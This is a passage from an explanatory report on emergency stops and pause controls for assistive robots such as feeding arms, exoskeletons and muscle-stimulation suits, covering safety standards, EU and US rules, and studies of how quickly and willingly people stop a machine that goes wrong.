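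The robot can also back away from a snag by itself, which resolved 20 of 23 snags. In three comparison trials where the robot neither went limp nor backed away, forces reached roughly 40 to 60 newtons and the user had to press an emergency stop. Going limp or backing away before the force gets that high is better than relying on the emergency stop.

### Starting again

Restarting can be as risky as the original movement, since the user may have changed position during the stop. After a requested pause, Rafiq and colleagues' robot waits for the user to type "resume", then continues from where it left off. In *WAFFLE*, the model that estimates when the user is ready for a bite sends both the stop and the proceed commands, so the robot can resume without being asked. This is convenient when the user has turned to talk to a friend, but if they stopped the robot because of pain, it shouldn't treat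 a few quiet seconds as permission to continue.

NimbRo's arms can stop themselves after a fault or a hard impact, and software then restarts them unless someone has pressed the manual stop. The arms return gradually to match the operator's current position, to avoid a sudden jerk. Lenz and colleagues added the automatic restart because helpers couldn't intervene during a competition run without ending it.

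This arrangement has a weakness for a machine attached to a person. If the operator pushes an arm past its limits, the arm stops, but the software treats this as a fault and restarts it. An operator who was pushing to get free would have to fight the arm again. A safer rule would let the machine clear its own faults, but require a deliberate signal from the user before it restarts after anything that might have been an attempt to stop it. A helper should still be able to move the machine away if the user can't respond.

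Some stops also take more work to recover from. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* explains that the company's robots need restarting after a category 0 or 1 stop, and that category 0 can wear out the brakes. The robot maker ABB prefers controlled stops partly because restarting the robot afterwards takes less work.

Someone who stops a feeding robot during dinner may lose a bite or have to call for help. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) compares eight feeding systems. All eight let the user stop the robot, but two, including the one from *Feel the Bite*, don't let the user restart it. In the paper's own study, a typical bite took from 1 to nearly 2.5 minutes, depending on the user. Someone who expects to lose that much time, or to need a carer, may put up with an uncomfortable movement instead of stopping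 the robot.

Their robot lets the user pause it and then continue, go back or steer the arm directly. Jonathan Ko, a man with quadriplegia who helped design the system, used it for ten meals over five days at home. He sometimes let the robot move the fork above his food, paused it, and steered the rest of the way himself. He knew the system unusually well, but his experience suggests that people will use a pause routinely if it doesn't end the meal.

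A pause that is easy to undo can't replace an emergency stop, because the pause may depend on software that has crashed. A machine can offer both, as NimbRo does, but a frightened user may press whichever control is closer, so the pause has to make the user safe too.

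## What do safety standards and laws require of the stop?

Designers can build a pause control in almost any way, but an emergency stop has to meet a detailed international standard. Speech recognisers and learned resistance detectors don't meet that standard, so they can supplement the required emergency stop but not replace it.

Bodies such as ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish safety standards, which, unlike laws, are voluntary. But in the European Union, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it.

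### What counts as an emergency stop

ISO 13850 covers emergency stops on nearly all machines. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), came up for periodic review in October 2025. It defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device" and sets these conditions, among others:

- A single human action triggers the stop.
- The stop works at all times and overrides everything else the machine is doing, but it must not interfere with functions such as releasing a trapped person.
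- The machine stays stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset must not start the machine.
- Stopping must not create new hazards.
- The user must not have to weigh the consequences before pressing.

The last condition is hard to meet when the safest response depends on the situation, as it does when a stimulated hand is holding hot tea. The designer has to make the response safe in every situation so that the user can press the stop without thinking.

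The standard lets an emergency stop trigger other protective actions, such as reversing a movement. A hugging robot could therefore open its arms when stopped, either before the power goes off or with springs. *ISO 13850* (2015), a summary by the US standards organisation ANSI, notes that switching a machine off doesn't remove the danger of trapping someone.

ISO 13850 exempts hand-held machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The maker of a self-balancing exoskeleton might claim the second exemption if cutting the power would make the wearer fall, but the wearer would still need a safe way to end the movement.

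Emergency stops also can't replace other protection, such as limits on force and speed. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024) quotes an American standard's explanation that the device "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard".

The stop device must also be directly accessible to the operator and to others who may need it, according to a requirement quoted in IDEC's *ISO13850*. Hand-operated devices should be 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. A button at that height may suit a carer but be unusable for someone with quadriplegia. The standard also permits ropes, foot pedals and bars that people push with their bodies, so a user who can't press a button but can lean or move a foot might still be able to use a compliant stop.

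### How reliable the stop has to be

A stop circuit can fail without anyone noticing until they need it. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades such systems from level a, the least reliable, to level e. Each performance level sets a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a fault that could leave the safety function unable to work. The top three levels are:

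| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | About 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | About 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | About 1,140 years |

The times assume that the machine runs continuously. At the highest failure rate allowed for level d, 10,000 machines running two hours a day would together have about seven dangerous failures a year. A failure would hurt someone only if it coincided with a need to stop the machine.

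Engineers reach a given level by using reliable parts, duplicating them, and making the system check itself for faults. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop, or the equivalent on another scale, and a designer's risk assessment may require a higher level. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists an emergency stop on an industrial arm at 2.87 dangerous failures per 100 million hours, which is level e. It lists the arm's protective stop, which connected safety equipment triggers, at 17.8 per 100 million hours, which is level d.

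### Can speech or resistance count?

A spoken command doesn't fit the definition of a manually actuated device, though none of these rules mentions speech. Specialists from the sensor maker Sick explain in Control Design that even a touchscreen, which the user at least presses, can't serve as the emergency stop. Pressing a compliant button physically forces electrical contacts apart, which a touchscreen can't do. A touchscreen can also lose power or be reprogrammed. Both objections apply to a microphone connected to a laptop and to the PR2 feeding robot's on-screen stop button, which is why the robot's separate run-stop matters.

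Performance levels create another difficulty, because they measure faults in the control system. A speech detector can be in perfect working order and still miss a slurred "stop". The standard has no simple way to convert recognition errors into failures per hour, but a rough calculation shows the size of the gap:

missed stops per hour = urgent stops needed per hour × miss rate

If a user urgently needs to stop the machine once every 100 hours and the detector misses 1% of commands, there will be an average of 0.0001 missed stops an hour. That is about 33 times the upper limit for level c and 100 times the limit for level d. The miss rate would have to be under 0.03% to get below the level c limit. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 10,000 stops in a row without a miss, compared with the 20 stops in VoiceGuard's test.

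Resistance detection is more likely to meet a performance level if it uses a fixed limit on torque or force, because engineers can analyse the sensors and circuits, duplicate them, and calculate how often they will fail. It would still normally count as a protective stop, because the machine triggers it when the limit is passed. A learned detector is harder to certify because its errors depend on how closely a new user resembles the people in its training data.

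A keyword spotter could still trigger the emergency stop as an addition to the required device. An IDEC specialist quoted by Control Design argues that a remote control can't replace that device but could offer another way to operate it, and the same reasoning seems to apply to speech. Wireless stops have to meet two conditions that would also suit a spoken one. The machine must stop automatically if it loses the connection for too long, which would deal with a crashed speech detector. According to IDEC, at least one emergency stop must also always be available on the machine itself.

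But if speech triggers the emergency stop, somebody has to reset the device by hand after every false alarm, and a user who can't move their arms would have to call a carer. For everyday use, it would be better to connect the spoken command to a pause that the user can undo.

### Standards for personal care and medical robots

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices*, applies to mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It requires manufacturers to eliminate these robots' hazards or reduce them to an acceptable level.

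ISO's *Robotics*, the draft second edition of the standard, was in its final approval stage in 2026. It widens the scope to service robots in homes and businesses but leaves out industrial and medical ones. It has separate provisions for stopping, braking and restarting. Its chapter on wearable robots covers loss of power, excessive assistance, movement beyond a joint's range, and movement out of step with the wearer.

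The draft bases the required reliability of each safety function on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. The last factor should lead to stricter requirements for a machine strapped to its user.

A separate standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024), the amended version of IEC 80601-2-78, covers medical robots that physically interact with patients to rehabilitate, assess, compensate for or alleviate impaired movement. It excludes artificial limbs and electric wheelchairs, and a new edition is in development. It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires that where a device needs an emergency stop, the operator be close enough and able to respond quickly enough to prevent harm.

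### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4(e), the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). This requirement is looser than ISO 13850. A spoken command could arguably be a "similar procedure", and an exoskeleton standing still under power could be in a safe state.

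The provision protects the assigned overseer's ability to intervene, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't guarantee that the person being moved by the machine can stop it. A rehabilitation clinic could assign oversight to a therapist, and a patient in an exoskeleton would then have to ask the therapist to press the button. At home, the user may be the only person available to oversee the machine.

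The requirement doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. The 2028 date applies to most machines that move or touch people. A model already on the market by the date that applies to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

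An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. In the same regulation, the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to parts that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. A learned detector that stops a robot when the user resists has a clear safety purpose. A language model that plans how to bend someone's wrist may be there for convenience, but it could still count as a safety component if its mistakes could cause injury.

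### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace its machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop has to end the danger as fast as possible without creating another, and trigger protective movements where necessary. Like ISO 13850, the regulation exempts hand-held machines and those where a stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

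It also requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A resistance detector that keeps adapting to its user would probably need this assessment, while one that stops learning before it goes on sale might not.

The July 2026 changes removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements, including Article 14. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace safety, expects this to spare manufacturers from doing two separate assessments. The Commission's wording will determine whether the new requirements give a stop to the person the machine touches or, like Article 14, to whoever oversees the machine.

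### The FDA's rules for exoskeletons

In the United States, section 890.3480 of the federal medical device rules covers powered exoskeletons for the legs. It puts them in class II, the middle risk class, and lists special controls that manufacturers must meet. Several affect the override:

- Simulated-use tests must show that commands and safeguards work under worst-case conditions, including after durability testing.
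- The manufacturer must verify and validate manual override controls, "if present".
- Clinical tests must consider how much supervision the wearer needs.
- Training must enable the clinician, the wearer and the companion to use all the safety features.

The words "if present" mean the rule doesn't itself require a manual override, but the FDA can still ask about a missing one when it reviews a device's risks. The rule also relies heavily on other people, which fits Eve's requirement for a trained companion within arm's reach.

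### Which machines fall under which rules?

The requirements depend on the purpose the manufacturer markets the machine for, as well as on how it works. EU law counts equipment intended to compensate for a disability as a medical device, so a feeding arm marketed to people with paralysis could fall under medical rules, while the same arm marketed as a household helper could fall under machinery rules.

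| Machine | Rules that apply, or probably would if it were sold |
|---|---|
| Eve | FDA exoskeleton rule; IEC 80601-2-78; in the EU, medical device law and possibly Article 14 from August 2028 |
| Obi and the experimental feeding, dressing and scratching arms | Medical device rules if sold to compensate for a disability; otherwise ISO 13482 and the Machinery Regulation |
| HuggieBot | ISO 13482 and the Machinery Regulation |
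| Exoskeletons for the arms | Medical device rules if sold for therapy, but not the FDA rule for leg exoskeletons |
| Muscle stimulation suits | Medical device rules if sold for therapy; probably not machinery rules |

Muscle stimulation fits machinery law poorly because the law defines a machine partly by its moving parts and its power source. In a stimulation suit, the moving parts are the user's limbs and the power comes from their muscles. A suit sold to teach piano might therefore fall outside both the machinery and the medical rules and be covered only by general product safety law.

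Most of the machines in the table are research prototypes, and the product rules generally don't apply to a prototype that stays in the laboratory. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A team that put a feeding robot in someone's home in the EU for a week couldn't assume the research exemption applied. The home trials of the PR2 and the muscle-controlled robot weren't attempts to sell a product, and in such studies ethics committees and the researchers themselves largely decide what protection is enough.

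A prototype can still have a certified stop if its builders start with a commercial robot arm. The certification covers only the arm as supplied, so it doesn't show that cutting the power is safe when the arm is holding a fork in someone's mouth. MIT's *Human Operator* wasn't built on a certified arm, and none of these rules required its student builders to add a stop before trying it on people.

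## Can people react in time?

In laboratory tests, people usually press a stop button within about half a second of a robot arm making a wrong movement, which is fast enough to stop a slow arm within a few centimetres. But most of the people in these tests were healthy, and they knew a fault was coming. Someone who has used a feeding robot for a hundred meals and is watching television while eating will probably react more slowly.

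### Perceiving, deciding and reaching

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, split a worker's response into three parts:

reaction time = perception time + decision time + movement time

In any override, the user has to notice, decide and act, and acting here means reaching for an emergency stop button. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, also counts the time the robot's controller takes to respond and the arm takes to brake.

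All of this has to happen before the arm arrives. If the arm is a distance *d* away and approaches at speed *v*, then:

time to contact = d/v

An arm's arrival time is its distance divided by its speed, so an arm 20 centimetres away that moves at 10 centimetres per second arrives in 2 seconds. (Helander and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as v/d.) The worker can get hurt by responding too late, or by wrongly deciding that the movement is safe and never pressing the button.

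Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but it takes longer when the movement is hard to see. The model combines the arm's speed, its size, its contrast with the background and the demands of the worker's other tasks into a single measure of how noticeable the movement is, *λ*:

perception time = I + Ke^(−(λ − δ))

Here *δ* is the least noticeable movement that a person could reasonably be expected to detect. Perceiving it takes *I* + *K*, which Helander and colleagues suggest is about 300 milliseconds. As the movement becomes more noticeable, the time falls towards *I*, perhaps 50 milliseconds. They proposed this equation as a framework for experiments and had not yet fitted it to data.

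For the reach to the button, they use a version of Fitts' law, a well-established rule that people take longer to hit a target when it is smaller or farther away:

movement time = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

*D* is the distance from the hand to the button, *S* is the size of the button, and *k* is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If *k* is 100 milliseconds, reaching a 2.5-centimetre button takes about 0.40 seconds from 40 centimetres away and 0.13 seconds from 5 centimetres away. Doubling the size of the distant button would save only about 0.1 seconds, less than moving it to 5 centimetres away.

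The law covers only hands that can move freely, not hands with a tremor or hands whose muscles the machine is stimulating.

### When stopping is expensive

Helander and colleagues model the decision with signal detection theory, which describes how people act on uncertain evidence. A movement can look odd but be harmless, or look normal but be dangerous. According to the theory, the best policy is to press the button when the evidence favours danger over safety by more than a certain ratio, *β*:

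β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

Here *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, and each cost is the difference between making that mistake and choosing correctly.

Suppose that 1 movement in 100 is dangerous and that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Then *β* is 1, and the user should press as soon as the evidence fits danger better than it fits safety. If a false alarm becomes ten times as bad, because the user can't restart the robot and has to call a carer, *β* rises to 10 and the user should wait for much stronger evidence.

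If dangerous movements look moderately different from safe ones (two standard deviations apart), raising *β* from 1 to 10 increases the share of dangerous movements that the user misses from 16% to 56% and reduces false alarms from 16% of safe movements to under 2%. People tend to adjust *β* less than the theory recommends. Someone who raised it only half as far, to 5.5, would miss 44% of dangerous movements.

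These figures assume that the user judges each movement only once. In practice, the user can judge an approaching spoon better as it gets closer, so someone who needs stronger evidence will often press later rather than not at all. People are slower to use a stop that is hard to recover from. Helander and colleagues describe a similar problem in factories, where pressure to "keep the line moving" discourages workers from stopping a robot.

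A more reliable robot has a similar effect. If only 1 movement in 1,000 is dangerous, *β* is about ten times what it is at 1 in 100, so a sensible user will want stronger evidence before interrupting the meal.

*A Robot Safety Experiment* examined decision cost together with robot speed and contrast in nine men aged 20 to 30.

The researchers measured how far the arm overran and counted how often the men failed to respond at all. The count matters because an average reaction time leaves out anyone who never reacts.

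### Stopping an arm that goes wrong

Helander and colleagues describe a 1984 Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and others. Participants pressed a button on a hand-held controller to raise a robot arm, but the arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average, they responded 0.53 seconds after the arm began to move. A response two standard deviations slower than average would take 1.42 seconds, and an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second would travel about 20 centimetres in that time.

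Japan's industrial safety association recommended a top speed of 14 centimetres per second for teaching a robot new movements, because a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot. The American standard allowed 25 centimetres per second, a limit that Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, the robot's arm would travel about 36 centimetres in 1.42 seconds and could hit the worker's face.

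The slow responses matter more for safety than the average does. The standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. But 1.42 seconds is only a rough guide to how slow people can be, because the study had just 11 participants. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes them as seven male students, three women and one person it calls "aged".

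The two accounts also differ on what participants did. In the shorter paper, participants pressed a stop button, but in Helander and Karwan's report, they released a button they were already holding. If the report is right, the 0.53 seconds doesn't include any time spent reaching.

Helander and colleagues then ran their own experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. The men watched a robot arm move repeatedly to a target and back, and hit a large button if it went past the target. The arm did this three times in every 20 to 30 movements. At 15 centimetres per second, the arm overran by an average of 6 centimetres, and at 45 centimetres per second by 10.9 centimetres.

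Tripling the speed less than tripled the overrun because the men noticed the faster arm sooner. Their reaction times fell from about 400 milliseconds at the lowest speed to about 250 at the highest. Slowing a robot down therefore makes it safer, but by less than it would if reaction times stayed the same.

People may also be too relaxed around a slow robot. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which students stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought was safe. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, but only 1.3 centimetres at 14 centimetres per second. At those speeds, the arm would have reached them in 0.42 and 0.09 seconds, and nobody can press a button in 0.09 seconds. The students may have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe, but users at home may similarly trust a slow feeding arm.

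*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested what else slows people down. Nine students and industrial workers monitored a robot while doing another task. When the arm moved unexpectedly, it travelled further before it stopped if the other task was more demanding, the room was very dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a limit of 17 centimetres per second for work near robots that lack a switch the worker has to hold down.

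At mealtimes, users often attend to something else while a robot feeds them. A user who turns to talk to a friend, for example, sees the spoon only at the edge of their vision.

### Reaching the button

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed only the reach for the stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a controller in one hand and rested three fingers of the other on a touch pad. When the robot moved erratically, they lifted their fingers and hit the stop button. Timing started when their fingers left the pad, so the results exclude the time taken to notice the movement and decide to respond.

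Average reach times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds across ten button positions and two sizes. Buttons on the front of the controller were the quickest to press, probably because the hand could move in one direction instead of going around a corner to the side or top.

The men hit a 2.5-centimetre button about 7% faster than one half that size, saving roughly 0.01 seconds. Fitts' law, with the constants that Helander and colleagues suggest, would predict a saving of at least 0.05 seconds. The buttons stuck out from the surface, so the men may have been able to slap them without aiming carefully. The exact size of the button seems to matter little for a healthy hand a few centimetres away.

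A guard around a stop button prevents accidental presses, but it also makes people slower and more likely to fail to press it. This is a poor compromise for someone with a tremor, who is more likely both to press the button by accident and to miss it in an emergency.

The button must also be within reach for people to press it quickly. Helander and Karwan visited a factory where workers cleaned the tip of a welding robot about 30 times a day. The workers couldn't reach the emergency stop from where they stood to clean it.

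### A hand on the robot

*Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993) comes closer to the situation of a person being touched by a machine. Participants rested a hand on an industrial robot and pressed a stop button when it suddenly moved. In other trials, they watched the robot without touching it. Nine participants were aged 64 to 75 and four were aged 22 to 24.

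With nothing else to do, people took an average of 224 milliseconds to respond to touch and 254 to sight. When they also had to read numbers aloud from a screen, the averages were 272 and 356 milliseconds, so touch helped more when people were busy. Fukaya's explanation is that a person can look away from a moving robot but can't easily ignore one that pulls their arm. One participant said the robot's movement carried their body along with it.

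Hearing was much less useful. In an earlier round with a smaller, quieter robot, people who had to listen for it to start moving missed 30% of its movements from 50 centimetres away and half of them from 150 centimetres.

Older people were not significantly slower than younger people when they only had to monitor the robot, but they were slower when they also had to do something else. In the hardest task, adding one to each digit before reading it out, they took an average of 440 milliseconds to respond by touch, compared with 292 for the younger group.

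The older participants also varied more. Three of the nine were about as fast as the young ones, and the other six were significantly slower. Fukaya calculates that in the hardest task, a response three standard deviations slower than average would take 863 milliseconds for the older group and 564 for the younger. Stopping an arm moving at 30 centimetres per second within 15 centimetres requires a response within 500 milliseconds.

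Fukaya also tried putting the stop button on the robot's arm, under the participant's hand, hoping that a robot moving towards the person would automatically press the button against their hand. But people leaned their hands on the robot and moved with it, so they still had to notice the movement and press the button with a finger. They did this slightly faster than when they held the button in their other hand.

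Designers can't count on contact to trigger a stop automatically, because a relaxed arm that moves along with a dressing robot may produce very little force for the robot to detect.

### Why real users may be slower

The participants in these experiments expected something to go wrong. Collins told the men that the robot was newly installed and malfunctioned often, and every trial included a malfunction. In Helander's experiment, at least one movement in ten was a fault, a rate that would make a home robot unusable.

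In Fukaya's earlier round, people who were only monitoring the robot reacted clearly more slowly when it moved after two to three minutes than when it moved after a few seconds. A user at home might go months without needing to stop the robot. Fukaya notes that factories sometimes add faulty items to an inspection line to keep inspectors alert. A feeding robot could similarly ask the user to practise a stop at the start of some meals.

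Participants had also practised. Collins gave each man 20 trial stops before the measurements began, and Helander gave each participant two. Many users of assistive machines may never have practised an emergency stop before they first need one.

Most participants also had little to fear and nothing else in their hands. The men in Collins's study stood behind a wooden barrier, out of the robot's reach. Fukaya's participants touched the robot, but they chose where to put their hand and stayed out of reach of the rest of the arm. None of them were being fed by a robot or wearing a motorized device on their leg.

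Real users could sometimes react faster, because a sharp pain is harder to overlook than an arm that goes slightly past its target, and a person can feel it without watching the robot. But users with reduced sensation may not feel that pain.

### Muscles react before people decide

When something suddenly moves a person's arm, the muscles respond before the person can react deliberately. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* gives the usual timings for the arm. A reflex through the spinal cord begins about 20 milliseconds after the muscle starts to stretch. If the stretch continues, a second reflex begins after 50 to 60 milliseconds and appears to involve the brain. The fastest deliberate response begins after 90 to 100 milliseconds.

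These times mark the start of electrical activity in the muscle. The muscle needs longer to produce enough force to push a machine away.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Uncovering dual pathways for the sense and control of balance*, Steketee (2025) compared automatic and deliberate responses in the same people. Eight healthy adults stood strapped to a board that moved as their bodies would if they were balancing freely. They wore blindfolds and headphones playing white noise. At unpredictable moments, the board tipped them forward with a brief pulse, as if their ankles had produced a sudden extra torque. They pressed a button when they noticed the pulse, while electrodes recorded their calf muscle activity.

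After a medium-strength pulse, the calf muscle responded in 92 milliseconds on average, and the person pressed the button in 311 milliseconds on average. After a pulse half as strong, the averages were 132 and 385 milliseconds. The muscles also responded to the weakest pulses, although people noticed only about half of those and one person noticed none.

Steketee then added random movement to make the pulses harder to pick out. With the strongest random movement, people noticed only 52% of the weaker pulses, down from 92%, and their average reaction time rose by about 0.1 seconds. Their muscle responses did not consistently slow. Steketee suggests that people wait for more evidence before pressing when the situation is uncertain, while the automatic system keeps correcting their balance.

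A machine that detected the automatic muscle response might therefore react about 0.2 seconds before the user pressed a button, and to some disturbances the user never noticed. But Steketee found the timing of these responses by averaging many trials, and an exoskeleton would have to recognise a response from a single noisy recording. Like the stretch-sensing ankle sleeve, it would also detect a disturbance rather than a wish to stop. Calf muscles tense during ordinary walking too, so muscle activity alone wouldn't reliably indicate a disturbance.

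Whether a reflex opposes the machine depends partly on what the person is prepared to do. *Temporal, but not Directional, Prior Knowledge Shortens Muscle Reflex Latency* cites experiments in which the later arm reflexes grew stronger when people knew when a push was coming or were told to resist it. *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses* (Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou, 2025) cites evidence that reflexes adapt to a planned movement only when the person has more than about 250 milliseconds to prepare. A spoken warning before each movement, like the one the EMS suit gives, might therefore help the user's reflexes as well as their decisions, though nobody has tested this with the suit.

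*The neuromechanics of the soleus for fall prevention in aging* reports that the later reflex responses of the soleus, a calf muscle, are slower, weaker and less adaptable in older people. An exoskeleton that relied on these reflexes could work worst for older people, who are the most likely to fall.

Few studies examine how people react to machines attached to them. *A Comprehensive Narrative Review of Abrupt Movements in Human–Robot Interaction* (Di Vincenzo, Digo and colleagues, 2026) found 32 studies of sudden, unexpected movements by people or robots. Only three involved exoskeletons, and the largest group dealt with industrial robot arms.

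### Startled movements

A person can jerk away from a robot that is working properly. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes an experiment in which a robot arm approached 29 people while researchers looked for involuntary movements caused by startle or surprise. These movements were most common the first time the robot approached.

The researchers used the results to build software that slows the robot when it is likely to startle someone. In a validation experiment, it prevented involuntary movements in five of six cases. Without such a limit, a robot that moves slowly enough to be physically safe can still startle people.

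A startled movement could trigger a useful stop if the user pushes the robot away. But it could also cause an injury, for example if the user jerks their head towards the robot's fork. People seem to get used to the robot quickly, so it would make sense to let new users watch several approaches from a distance before the robot comes near their face.

### Acting and speaking while afraid

Fear doesn't always slow people down. *Freeze for action* (2017) reviews experiments on freezing,

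 the stillness and slowed heartbeat that a threat can cause. In one that the review describes, people played a shooting game in which they risked an electric shock. They froze more when they were armed and could prevent the shock than when they were unarmed and could do nothing. In a follow-up study, stronger activity in a brain region involved in freezing went with faster responses afterwards.

Freezing can therefore be a way to prepare to act. But the players knew what the threat was and which action would prevent it. A user who doesn't understand what an exoskeleton is doing may not know how to respond.

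Threat may impair speech more than hand movements. *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition* reports that, in line with earlier studies, people responded more slowly by voice than by hand in a simple laboratory task that involved no threat.

Evidence on how fear affects the voice is limited. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, a systematic review, includes one study that linked anxiety to quieter speech and longer pauses. Findings on pitch were mixed. A quieter "stop" is harder to detect over motor noise.

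Anxiety can prevent some people from speaking at all. *A Physiological Approach to Vocalization and Expanding Spoken Language for Adolescents* describes young people with selective mutism, an anxiety disorder, who badly want to speak in certain situations but feel physically unable to. Their difficulty arises in social situations and may have little in common with a sudden fright. Still, a user with severe anxiety should have a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on their voice.

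### Comparing a button, a word and a push

Suppose a robot arm is washing someone's forearm at 10 centimetres per second and moves towards a sore patch. The table gives estimates of how far the arm would travel before stopping if the user pressed a nearby button, said "stop" or pushed back. Values marked with an asterisk are assumptions.

| Step | Button | Saying "stop" | Pushing back |
|---|---|---|---|
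| Noticing and deciding | 0.40 s* | 0.40 s* | 0.40 s* |
| Acting | 0.15 s to reach and press | 0.40 s to say the word* | 0.15 s to build up enough force* |
| Machine detects the signal and halts | 0.10 s* | 0.21 s | 0.10 s* |
| **Total** | **0.65 s** | **1.01 s** | **0.65 s** |
| **Overrun distance** | **6.5 cm** | **10.1 cm** | **6.5 cm** |

The reach time is within the range Collins measured. The 0.21 seconds is VoiceGuard's median time from the end of the word to the arm's last movement. The distances are slightly too high because they are calculated as if the arm kept its full speed until it stopped.

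Speech is slowest mainly because the word takes time to say. Even if the detector responded instantly, a voice stop would still take 0.80 seconds, longer than the button. Adding a wake word that takes half a second to say would bring the total to about 1.5 seconds and the distance travelled to 15 centimetres.

The button loses much of its advantage if the user has to reach for it. By Fitts' law, reaching a small button 40 centimetres away takes about 0.40 seconds instead of 0.15, which brings the total to 0.90 seconds. The added delay was similar in Fukaya's earlier round, where people took 0.390 seconds to respond when their hand was already on the button and 0.718 seconds when it wasn't.

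Pushing back could be the fastest method if the person does it by reflex. If the muscles respond after 0.1 seconds, the total stopping time falls to 0.35 seconds and the distance the arm travels falls to 3.5 centimetres. But a washcloth that slides smoothly along the skin may not stretch any muscle fast enough to cause a reflex. And if the push doesn't reach the machine's threshold, the arm won't stop.

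Differences between people can matter as much as the choice of control. In Sugimoto's experiment, the standard deviation in reaction time was 0.45 seconds, larger than the 0.36-second gap between the button and the spoken stop in the table. A user who reacts 0.45 seconds more slowly would let the arm travel another 4.5 centimetres with either control.

Designers can reverse the calculation to set a speed limit, dividing the distance the arm can safely travel by the time needed to stop it. An arm that must stop within 5 centimetres could move at up to 7.7 centimetres per second if the user has a button nearby, or 5 if the user relies on speech. For a speaker who reacts 0.45 seconds more slowly, the limit would be about 3.4 centimetres per second. At that speed, the last 20 centimetres of a spoon's approach would take about 6 seconds instead of 2.

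## Do people use the stop when the machine is wrong?

A fast reaction helps only if the person decides to stop the machine. In studies where a machine moved wrongly, either by accident or because researchers planned it, people often noticed the problem but did something else first. Some let the movement finish, some asked for another attempt, and some looked to another person to act.

### Deliberate mistakes in muscle stimulation

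Ho and colleagues tested how people respond when electrical stimulation moves them the wrong way. Twelve adults, aged 25 on average, each did six tasks. The stimulation for opening an unfamiliar window was correct. The other five tasks began with a deliberate error:

- **Pill bottle:** the stimulation turned the cap without first pushing it down.
- **Magnetic sweeper for picking up nails:** it pulled the release lever before the sweeper had picked anything up.
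- **Disposable camera:** it added elbow movements that had nothing to do with taking a photograph.
- **Avocado tool:** it turned the person's neck instead of the hand holding the tool.
- **Spray can:** it shook the left hand while the can was in the right.

If the participant said "EMS, think again", the correct stimulation followed.

All 12 people opened the window. They also succeeded in 54 (90%) of the 60 trials that began with an error. One person couldn't open the pill bottle. In the other five failures, people painted with the spray can but didn't report understanding that they should shake it first.

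Participants recovered by asking the system to think again in 65% of the trials with errors, and worked around the error themselves in 28%. These shares add up to more than the 90% of trials that succeeded, apparently because the first is a share of all 60 trials (39) and the second is a share of the 54 successes (15). In one workaround, a participant felt the left hand shaking and shook the can with the right. Others ignored the wrong step or added a missing one.

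When a movement was wrong, seven of the 12 participants let the stimulation carry on at least once and judged it by the result. One of them asked for a new plan only after seeing that the left hand was just "shifting the paper around". Eight asked for a new plan at least once as soon as a movement seemed illogical. Participants also liked to feel movements again, and over the six tasks they said "repeat" an average of 15.3 times each and "slow down" 2.6 times.

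Four people thought that purposeless movements had a purpose. One decided that the elbow movements were meant to bring the camera's viewfinder up to the eye. Assuming that strange movements have a purpose may help people learn more from a good teacher, but it may also make them slow to stop a machine that has gone wrong.

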